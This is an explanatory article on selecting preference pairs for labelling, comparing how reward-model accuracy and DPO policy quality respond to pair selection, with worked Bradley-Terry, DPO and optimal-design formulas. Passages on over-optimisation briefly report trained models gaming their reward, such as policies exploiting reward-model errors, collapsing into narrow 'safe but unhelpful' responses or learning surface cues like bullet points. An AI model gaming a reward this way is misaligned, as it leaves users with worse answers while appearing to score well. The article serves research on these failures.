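# Choosing which preference comparisons to label: selecting response pairs for better preference classification or for better generated text

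## Preference comparisons, labels and the two measures of success

A preference comparison is a prompt with two responses, shown to a judge who chooses the better one. The judge's choice is the label. Developers of language models collect many thousands of these labels and tune their models on them, because people can usually say which of two answers they prefer even when they could not write a good answer themselves or score one consistently. Human labels cost money, and expert labels are especially expensive, while generating another response costs very little. A project therefore has far more possible comparisons than it can pay to label, so it has to choose among them.

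Which comparisons to label depends on what the labels are for. The same labels can train a model to predict which response people will prefer or to write responses people prefer, but the comparisons that help most with one goal may do little for the other.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Summarising forum posts is a standard test case. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used Reddit posts as prompts. A language model already trained on human-written summaries writes two summaries of a post, A and B, and the judge reads the post and picks one, say A. The post, the two summaries and the choice of A are then added to the training data as one record. The record doesn't include how much better A was, or why.

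Judges disagree more often when the two responses are close in quality. In a human study that Rafailov and colleagues ran on such summaries, people agreed with each other 87% of the time when one summary came from a much weaker setting of the model, but only 65% of the time when both came from well-tuned models. Label noise is the chance that a single label contradicts the usual preference of the judge or the population.

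The judge can also be another language model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a large model score each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and counted the response with the higher average as the winner. Using a model as the judge makes it practical to compare many ways of choosing pairs, but a method that works with one consistent automatic judge still needs to be tested with many human judges.

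Nearly all the methods in this field turn labels into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the probability of a win depends only on the reward gap between the two responses:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the true reward gap is 2. Then e^(−2) is about 0.135, and A wins with probability 1/1.135, or 88%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so the labels determine rewards only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

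The model is convenient, but it predicts almost no mistakes when the gap is wide, whereas people misread and misclick at any gap. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random. With that correction, the 88% above becomes 84%, and the figure cannot exceed 95% however wide the gap. A single score per response also hides differences of taste. If half the population strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, the model assigns a gap of zero, as it would for two responses that nobody can tell apart.

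A reward model is a model trained on labels to estimate these scores. The developer typically takes a language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a comparison that A won, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r now stands for the model's predicted scores. If the predicted gap is 2 in A's favour, the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 in B's favour, the loss is 2.13, and training pulls hard in the other direction.

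### From rewards to text

A reward model only scores text. To get better text, the developer has to change the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. The usual target is the KL-regularised objective:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π writes, and π₀ is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before preference tuning. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards odd text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers. The classic way to maximise J is PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them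 with the reward model and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began from the known solution of the objective. For any reward r, the best policy is

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But solving the equation for the reward gives

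r(x, y) = β · log(πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

and the awkward last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the reward gap, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward: β times the log of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, for a comparison that A won:

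DPO loss = −log σ( β · log(π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)) − β · log(π(B | x)/π₀(B | x)) )

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of summary A by 12 and lowered summary B's by 8. The gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the policy, used as a predictor, gives A an 88% chance of winning. Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and the update is larger the more the implicit reward favors the loser.

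DPO therefore trains a single model that both generates text and predicts preferences. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) notes that an ordinary reward model and an implicit one can share the same data, loss and underlying language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. One DPO run can be evaluated on both of the measures that follow.

### Two ways to score the result

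Discriminative performance is how well a model predicts which of two responses is preferred in held-out comparisons, meaning those not used in training. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward. The other common score is log-likelihood, the average log of the probability the model gave to the judges' labels. Accuracy ignores confidence, so a prediction of 51% for the preferred response counts as much as one of 99%. With log-likelihood, the losses for these predictions (the negative log of each probability) are 0.67 and 0.01, and confident mistakes produce large losses.

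Many recent studies use a public benchmark in place of their own held-out labels. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In five of the domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without a certain letter. The benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model recognises correct answers, which is narrower than testing whether it predicts a particular group's tastes. A team that collects labels from its own users therefore also needs held-out labels from those users.

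Generative performance is how good the tuned policy's own responses are. The most common score is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed reference model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that many papers report. It uses 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference model and the basis of the automatic judge. The score is the judge's average probability of preferring the evaluated model, so a model compared with itself scores 50%.

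Win rates are easy to distort. When Dubois and colleagues asked that same GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They correct for this with a regression that estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. The correction narrows the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and it brings the ranking of models closer to the one produced by human votes on the public site Chatbot Arena. The judge's instructions also affect win rates. In one comparison of two tuned models by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when asked to consider conciseness but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt, so changing the prompt reversed the winner.

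Task benchmarks avoid some of this by using questions with checkable answers. Melikidze and colleagues averaged a length-controlled win rate with scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions), and they reported RewardBench 2 separately. They also measured run-to-run variation and therefore disregard differences below 0.008 on the text benchmarks and 0.02 on RewardBench 2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Few papers on selecting comparisons report both preference classification and the quality of generated text, although Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy gave only a rough indication of how good a policy PPO would produce.

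In artificial settings, a researcher knows the true reward and can compute J(π) directly. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) bases its theory on J(π), which measures generative performance because it depends on the text the policy produces.

The terms "discriminative" and "generative" can be confusing here because the literature also uses them for types of reward model. *RRC* (2026) defines a discriminative reward model as one that outputs a score, and a generative one as one that produces its reward by writing text. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual form of generative reward model, which writes an explanation and then a verdict for A or B. The probability the model gives to the verdict serves as the reward. Such a model is still evaluated by how often its verdict is right, so the 79.5% that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as a generative judge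 on RewardBench 2 is a discriminative result. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also classifies implicit rewards as discriminative, although they come from a policy that writes text.

### The selection loop

A selection rule, which papers often call an acquisition function, scores possible comparisons and picks which ones to label. In active selection, the rule uses a model's current estimates, which are updated in a repeating loop of four steps: generating candidate responses, scoring the possible pairs, having a judge label the chosen pairs, and retraining the model on all labels so far.

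In the system that Melikidze and colleagues built, for example, 30 open-weight models from 12 families answer each prompt, which makes 435 possible pairs. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model predicts the reward of every response. The ensemble's average is the reward estimate, and the spread among its members represents epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would remove. The selection rule uses these two numbers to pick one pair per prompt. The judge labels the batch, the researchers retrain the ensemble, and the process repeats with the next batch of prompts. At the end, the researchers train a new reward model and a new DPO policy on the collected labels, and evaluate those rather than the ensemble that chose the comparisons.

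The loop can also consist of a single round. Han and colleagues choose every pair before collecting any labels, noting that annotation usually happens in batches prepared in advance. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes an intermediate approach in which a rule picks several pairs at once from a fixed pool so that annotators can work in parallel. According to the slides, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of the annotation cost, but this figure doesn't predict the saving for a particular model and pool.

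The loop involves three choices: which prompts to collect labels for, which responses to generate for them, and which two of those responses to compare. Published methods often vary only one of these, and a result about one choice is little evidence about the other two. Melikidze and colleagues label exactly one pair for every prompt and collect answers from all thirty models, so their experiments test the choice of pair. They leave the choice of prompts and models to future work. Han and colleagues generate all responses with the reference model and spread one labelling budget over all pairs from all prompts, so a difficult prompt can receive many labels and an easy one none.

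### Selecting before labelling, filtering after it

Some papers on "data selection" start from comparisons that already have labels and keep the most useful ones. This is filtering, and it saves training compute but not labelling money, because the labels have already been paid for. Han and colleagues make this distinction between their method and earlier work that picked an informative subset of labelled data. Filtering is also easier than selecting pairs before they are labelled, because it can use the labels, for example to remove a comparison in which the judge seems to have made a mistake. Researchers often test selection rules on labelled datasets, which is a fair simulation as long as the rule has no access to a pair's label until it has chosen that pair.

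Counting the judgements that a procedure needs is a quick way to tell the two apart. In the comparison by Melikidze and colleagues, pairing the best of a prompt's thirty responses with the worst requires a judge to assess all thirty first, even though it sounds like selection. Their active rules need a judgement on only two responses. One shortcut needs no judgements because it pairs a large model's response with one from a small model in the same family and assumes that the large model's response is better.

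### An early case

Active selection of comparisons predates its use on language models. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing people two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. They trained three reward predictors on different resamplings of the labels. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) expresses this disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of predictors that favour the first clip. With three predictors, the formula can take only two values, 0 when they all agree and 2/9 when one disagrees, so it gives a very coarse ranking.

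Disagreement sampling had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and reported that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Collecting labels throughout training had a clearer benefit. When they gathered all the labels at the start, the reward predictor had no data from the situations that the agent reached later, and one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. A later robotics paper, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), adopts disagreement sampling because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison of sampling methods.

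Labels were cheap in that setting. The 2017 paper estimates that 5,000 of them took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so a better selection rule could have saved little money. The rule selected pairs for which the reward predictions were uncertain, but the researchers scored the agents on how well they behaved.

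## Why a more accurate preference classifier need not produce better text

Up to a point, a reward model that predicts preferences more accurately trains a better policy. Beyond that point, accuracy and policy quality are only loosely related. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores within each pair in a fixed set. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and on whether they remain reliable for text unlike anything that people labelled.

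### Whose responses the accuracy covers

Accuracy is an average over the pairs tested, so easy pairs raise it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) isolates this effect by keeping the order of the responses to each prompt but spacing their true scores evenly, so that no two are nearly tied. Models trained on the evenly spaced scores reached substantially higher accuracy, mostly because they made fewer mistakes on the closest pairs. A reward model can therefore score well on a benchmark that pairs correct answers with obvious errors, yet struggle to rank two similar answers from the same policy.

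In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far the two kinds of accuracy can differ. They used a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges, so they knew the "true" reward of every response. Their policy was a tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They trained five reward models for it, varying the share of prompts paired with on-policy responses. The other prompts had responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by many models.

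The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs correctly ranked 76.2% of such pairs, but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's own responses correctly ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs. Selecting by UltraFeedback accuracy would favor the first model, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models with its pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training a policy.

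### The size of the predicted gap

If a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, and the KL weight β is 1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of σ(predicted reward gap). That probability is 52.5% for a reward model that predicts a gap of 0.1, and 95.3% for one that predicts a gap of 3. Both reward models order the pair correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. But if the true rewards are 0 and 3, the average reward is 1.57 under the first tuned policy and 2.86 under the second, compared with 1.5 before tuning.

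A developer who noticed the small gap could cut β to 1/30 and get the second policy from the first reward model. Uniformly small gaps are therefore easy to repair. A reward model that separates responses the policy never writes, but gives nearly equal scores to the ones it does write, is harder to repair because a smaller β would magnify the model's mistakes along with its useful distinctions. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves the related result that a reward model's ranking error and squared error are in general incomparable.

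Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of the predicted rewards over responses sampled from the policy for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the predicted rewards of two such responses. PPO makes larger updates when responses score further from the policy's average, so its updates are tiny when all the likely responses score about the same. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, other things equal. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten.

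The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misorders almost every pair is fast if it scores one good response far above everything else.

To test this on a real model, the researchers built a sixth reward model by compressing the gaps in the true reward without changing the order. It had 100% accuracy, but its variance on a common scale was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models. They then tuned the policy with each reward model using RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. Tuning with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than tuning with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of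 only 0.256.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy may not hold generally, because it comes from a handful of reward functions, one of them designed to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship changes with the models included.

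High variance can't replace accuracy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate on the original RewardBench (65.4) induced the highest variance for every starting policy. It also produced the largest rise in its own reward, but without a matching rise in the true reward. The best reward model depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for all policies.

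Some ranking mistakes even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses. In the simplest setting, where responses share no features, the push that training gives each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy writes a bad response (reward 0) 60% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 39% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.205. The push is 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008 for the excellent one, or about 14 times as large for the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at 0, only the excellent one gets a positive push.

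Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build accuracy measures that weight each mistake by the harm it does in training. These measures usually correlated better with the tuned policy's performance than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

### Optimising past the labels

Tuning favours responses that the reward model scores highly, whether they are good or the model overrates them. If 1,000 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response will score about 3.2 points above average entirely because of error. Errors tend to be larger for kinds of responses with few labels, so tuning tends to favour those responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the optimised policy produces a different distribution of responses from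 the one people labelled, and that accurate predictions on the old distribution do not guarantee accurate predictions on the new one.

In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the standard experiment in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point and then declined. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels but found no clean law for its effect, which makes it harder to set a labelling budget. DPO shows the same rise and fall in quality, although it has no separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a DPO policy that is optimised too far concentrates on a narrow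 set of safe but unhelpful responses.

Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 in a pairwise format (easier than the usual choice among four). The two models' scores were also within a point on two other benchmarks. The researchers used each model to tune the same Qwen3-8B policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on downstream tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

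Lai and colleagues trace the collapse to verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to produce bullet points without the sympathy. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasons unsound for 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Two reward models can differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that explanation, but it does show that a half-point difference in accuracy is a poor guide to which model will produce better text when used for training.

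### How well benchmark scores predict tuned policies

Accuracy is a good guide for best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the one the reward model scores highest is used. The policy never changes, and only the order of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in this setting. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select among 16 responses to prompts from seven task benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 score and task performance.

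They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO model trained on comparable preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models used for PPO | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
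| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 deliberately bad ones, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark scores varied by 19 points with almost no effect on the policy, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet barely improved the policy. The worst reward model, which scored far below chance, left the policy 16 points below its starting level. So a reward model has to be reasonably accurate, but beyond that, its fit with the policy matters more than a higher benchmark score.

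Results differ on other benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of tuning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models recognise individual users' preferences, claims a significantly higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks have. Both findings are consistent with accuracy being a useful measure when the test pairs resemble the ones that matter in tuning.

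A more accurate judge can also lead to a worse policy when it labels pairs for DPO. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had two models score the same four responses to each instruction, built comparisons from the scores and tuned Tulu 3 8B SFT on 30,000 pairs. A specialised reward model scored 94.3 on the original RewardBench, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general chat model, scored 84.0. The chat model's labels gave the better policy on all six test suites, by 1.4 points on average. The judges also differ in size and type, so this one counterexample can't show that accuracy was irrelevant.

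### Pairs that DPO leaves in the wrong order

With DPO, the classifier and the writer are the same model, but its classification accuracy and the quality of its text need not rise together. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often tuned models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Popular open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, did so for less than 60% of pairs on common preference datasets. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, by the point of lowest validation loss it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly.

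This ranking uses the policy's raw probabilities, whereas the implicit reward measures the change from the reference model, so the two can order the same pair differently. Suppose the reference model gives the losing response a log-probability 20 higher than the winning one's, and β is 0.1. DPO starts with a loss of 0.69 on this pair, and the policy doesn't give the winning response the higher probability until the loss drops below 0.13. At a loss of 0.2, the implicit reward gives the winning response an 82% chance of being preferred, so the model classifies the pair correctly but is still more likely to write the losing response.

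Leaving a pair in that order can be optimal. If the true reward gap is only 1, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective has a log-probability difference of 1/0.1 − 20 = −10, which still favours the loser. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies this as the case where DPO and reward-model-based tuning differ, because the DPO loss still pushes the winner up. This explains only part of what Chen and colleagues saw, because they estimated that perfect optimisation would typically rank well over 90% of pairs correctly for most of the models they examined.

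They also measured win rate during DPO training. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. Win rate then fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving, so a developer who tracked only held-out comparisons would have kept training.

*FocalPO* (2025) found that giving extra weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly worked better than concentrating on pairs it misranks. This counts against selecting pairs only because the model misranks them.

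*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that the choice of pairs alone can determine whether DPO improves a policy. In its example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter, so raising the probability of response 1 lowers that of response 2. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO produced a policy that favoured response 2 and had an average reward of 1.17. With 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 and only five of each other pair, the policy favoured response 1 and its average reward was 0.895, less than the 1.0 from choosing at random. The many comparisons that response 1 won against response 3 raised its probability and therefore lowered that of response 2, the best response.

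### Matching the test to the purpose

In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, a selection rule that raised a reward model's RewardBench 2 score from 50 to 68 would not have visibly improved the text. The same gain might well be worthwhile for best-of-N sampling. Some selection rules improve either preference classification or generated text without improving the other. Testing a rule meant to improve generated text therefore requires tuning one policy on the comparisons it selects and another on the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, then comparing the text they generate. Accuracy on held-out labels is a sufficient test only when the aim is to predict preferences.

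## What one labelled comparison teaches, and for which target

Each label is the answer to one either-or question, so it carries little information about a model with many parameters. It carries more when the answer was uncertain beforehand and when the answer depends strongly on the parameters. Statisticians derived formulas for both effects decades ago for planned experiments, and the formulas apply to preference comparisons almost unchanged. How much an error in each parameter matters is a separate question, and it depends on whether the goal is a better preference classifier or a better policy.

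### One comparison and one parameter

If A beats B with probability p, and the label is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, the variance of the label is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Stanford's slides recommend measuring where uncertainty is highest. The recommendation comes from a model of test-taking in which the most informative question for a person is one they have an even chance of getting right.

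In that model every question is equally sensitive to the person's ability. Comparisons of text are not equally sensitive to a reward model's parameters. Take the simplest case, in which a response's reward is θ times one measured feature, say the number of correct steps in a solution. If A and B differ by z in that feature, the true reward gap is θz and p = σ(θz). The Fisher information measures how far one label narrows down θ on average:

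information = p(1 − p) · z²

The factor z² appears because a small change in θ moves the reward gap z times as much. After n such labels, the standard error of the estimate of θ is roughly 1/√(n × information). The values below are for θ = 1.

| Feature difference z | Win probability p | Label variance p(1 − p) | Information about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
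| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 (the maximum) |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |

Labelling the pair whose result is hardest to predict gives the least information about θ here. One label at z = 2.4 gives about as much information as 44 labels at z = 0.2. The standard error is about 1, as large as θ itself, after 100 labels on the nearly tied pairs (z = 0.2), but only 0.15 after 100 labels on pairs with z = 2.4.

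Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain the drop at wide gaps by comparing it to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either. Comparing near-duplicates also reveals little about θ, because the result would be just as uncertain for almost any value of θ.

The best z depends on θ, the parameter being estimated. Information peaks where θz is about 2.4, so a developer who believes θ is 0.5 when it is actually 1 will choose pairs with z = 4.8 and get 0.19 units of information per label instead of 0.44. Statisticians call a design locally optimal when it is best only for particular values of the unknown parameters, and *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) studies such designs. Active selection addresses this problem by re-estimating the parameters between batches.

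The peak also depends on judges almost never erring when the gap is wide. If judges answer at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for their human judges, the same calculation puts the peak at about z = 2, with information of 0.27, and the information at z = 4 falls from 0.28 to 0.07. Researchers disagree about whether close or clearly unequal pairs work better in practice. The formula alone can't settle this, because it depends on how feature differences and reward gaps are related in the candidate pool.

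### From one parameter to many

A real reward model has many features. Shen and colleagues take the numbers that a network computes just before its final layer, a vector φ(x, y) for prompt x and response y, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them with weights θ. If d is the difference φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), one label contributes

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢdⱼ. The sum of these contributions over all labelled comparisons is the information matrix M. Its inverse, M⁻¹, approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. Stanford's slides arrive at the same matrix for DPO by treating the policy as log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt.

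The matrix shows which parameters can be estimated separately from a set of labels. Suppose the features are correctness and tone, and the current estimate of both weights is zero, so every p is 0.5. A pair that differs by 2 in correctness but not in tone adds 1 to the entry for correctness and nothing to the other entries. If A scores 2 higher on both, the label adds 1 to all four entries. However many such labels are collected, they give information about the sum of the two weights but none about their difference. Pairs in which the more correct response has the worse tone give information about the difference.

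To rank whole sets of comparisons, a selection rule has to reduce M to one number. D-optimal design maximises its determinant. As *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains, a larger determinant means a smaller region of parameter values that remain plausible. Adding one more comparison raises the logarithm of the determinant by

log(1 + p(1 − p) · dᵀM⁻¹d)

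so a pair is valuable if it differs in directions that earlier labels left uncertain. If M starts as the identity matrix and p(1 − p) times the squared length of d is 1, the first label gains log 2, or 0.69. An identical pair then gains 0.41 and a third gains 0.29, while a pair in an untouched direction still gains 0.69. D-optimal selection therefore spreads labels across different kinds of comparison without a separate rule for diversity.

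Other designs summarise the uncertainty differently. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances, and E-optimal design minimises the variance in the worst direction. V-optimal design minimises tr(M⁻¹L), where L is a matrix of weights and tr (the trace) sums a matrix's diagonal entries. *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design* (2017) treats A-optimality as the special case in which every direction has the same weight. In *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026), L is the average of x xᵀ over the points where predictions have to be good. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so practical rules approximate it.

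Such weights do not change which set of comparisons has the largest determinant, because doubling the weight on one direction multiplies every set's determinant by the same factor. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality for reward models partly because it doesn't require a list of responses whose rewards the model will have to predict. That is convenient when nobody knows how the model will be used, but a team that does know can choose comparisons better suited to that use.

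### The weights for a preference classifier

With fixed features, the Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, so theorems about logistic classifiers carry over. Chen and Biros (2024), in *FIRAL*, study the excess log-loss, which is how much worse a trained classifier does on its target cases than the best possible parameters would. Given enough labels, they prove that it lies between two multiples of

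tr(H_q⁻¹ H_p) / n

where n is the number of labels, H_q is the average information matrix of the labelled cases, and H_p is the average information matrix of the cases that the classifier has to predict. Both include the factor p(1 − p). With a single parameter, the trace is just one information divided by the other, hence the name Fisher information ratio in *Asymptotic Analysis of Objectives based on Fisher Information in Active Learning* (2016).

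For preference classification, H_p comes from the held-out comparisons. A direction gets a large weight if the responses in those comparisons often differ along it and the outcomes are uncertain, even if the policy never writes responses that differ in that way.

The ratio also gives a baseline for random selection. If the labelled comparisons are a random sample of the target comparisons, H_q equals H_p and the trace is the number of parameters. Both multiples approach one half as labels accumulate, so a classifier with 100 parameters and 1,000 random labels has an excess log-loss of about 0.05. A selection rule can improve on that only if the pool contains comparisons that are more informative than the average target comparison in the parameter directions that matter for the target.

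Chen and Biros tested their rule on images of digits and everyday objects, where it made fewer classification errors than five other methods. Their theorem is about log-loss, however, and the design that minimizes log-loss may not be the most accurate.

### The weights for a policy

Han and colleagues derive the corresponding weights for generated text. They measure the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is the best policy under the KL-regularised objective and π̂ is the policy that DPO produces from the labels. Once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,

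J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (C/n) · tr(I(θ*) Σ_D†)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- D is the design: the probability of drawing each pair in the candidate pool for labelling. The number of labels is n.
- θ stands for the policy's parameters, and θ* for their values in the best policy.
- Σ_D is the average of g gᵀ over pairs drawn from D, where g is the gradient, at θ*, of the gap in implicit reward between the two responses. For a log-linear policy, g is β times the feature difference d.
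- The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and leaves the other directions at zero.
- I(θ*) is the policy's own Fisher information. It measures how much the distribution of responses shifts when the parameters move in a given direction. For a log-linear policy, it is the covariance of the features among the responses that the policy writes to one prompt, averaged over prompts.
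- C depends on δ and on the constants in the assumptions, but not on n.

I(θ*) therefore has the same role here as H_p has for a classifier. It gives more weight to a direction the more the best policy's likely responses differ along it.

The proof has three steps. The first relates the shortfall in quality to the error in the parameters. The shortfall is exactly β times the KL divergence of π̂ from π*, averaged over prompts. This average divergence has its minimum, zero, at θ*, where its curvature is I(θ*), so for a small parameter error Δ the shortfall is about (β/2) · ΔᵀI(θ*)Δ.

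The second step bounds Δ for DPO. Training stops where the gradient of the loss is zero, and randomness in the labels shifts that point away from θ*. The shift is largest in directions where few labelled pairs differ, because the loss curves only gently there. Han and colleagues show that the covariance of Δ is at most a constant times Σ_D†/n, and substituting this bound into the first step gives the trace.

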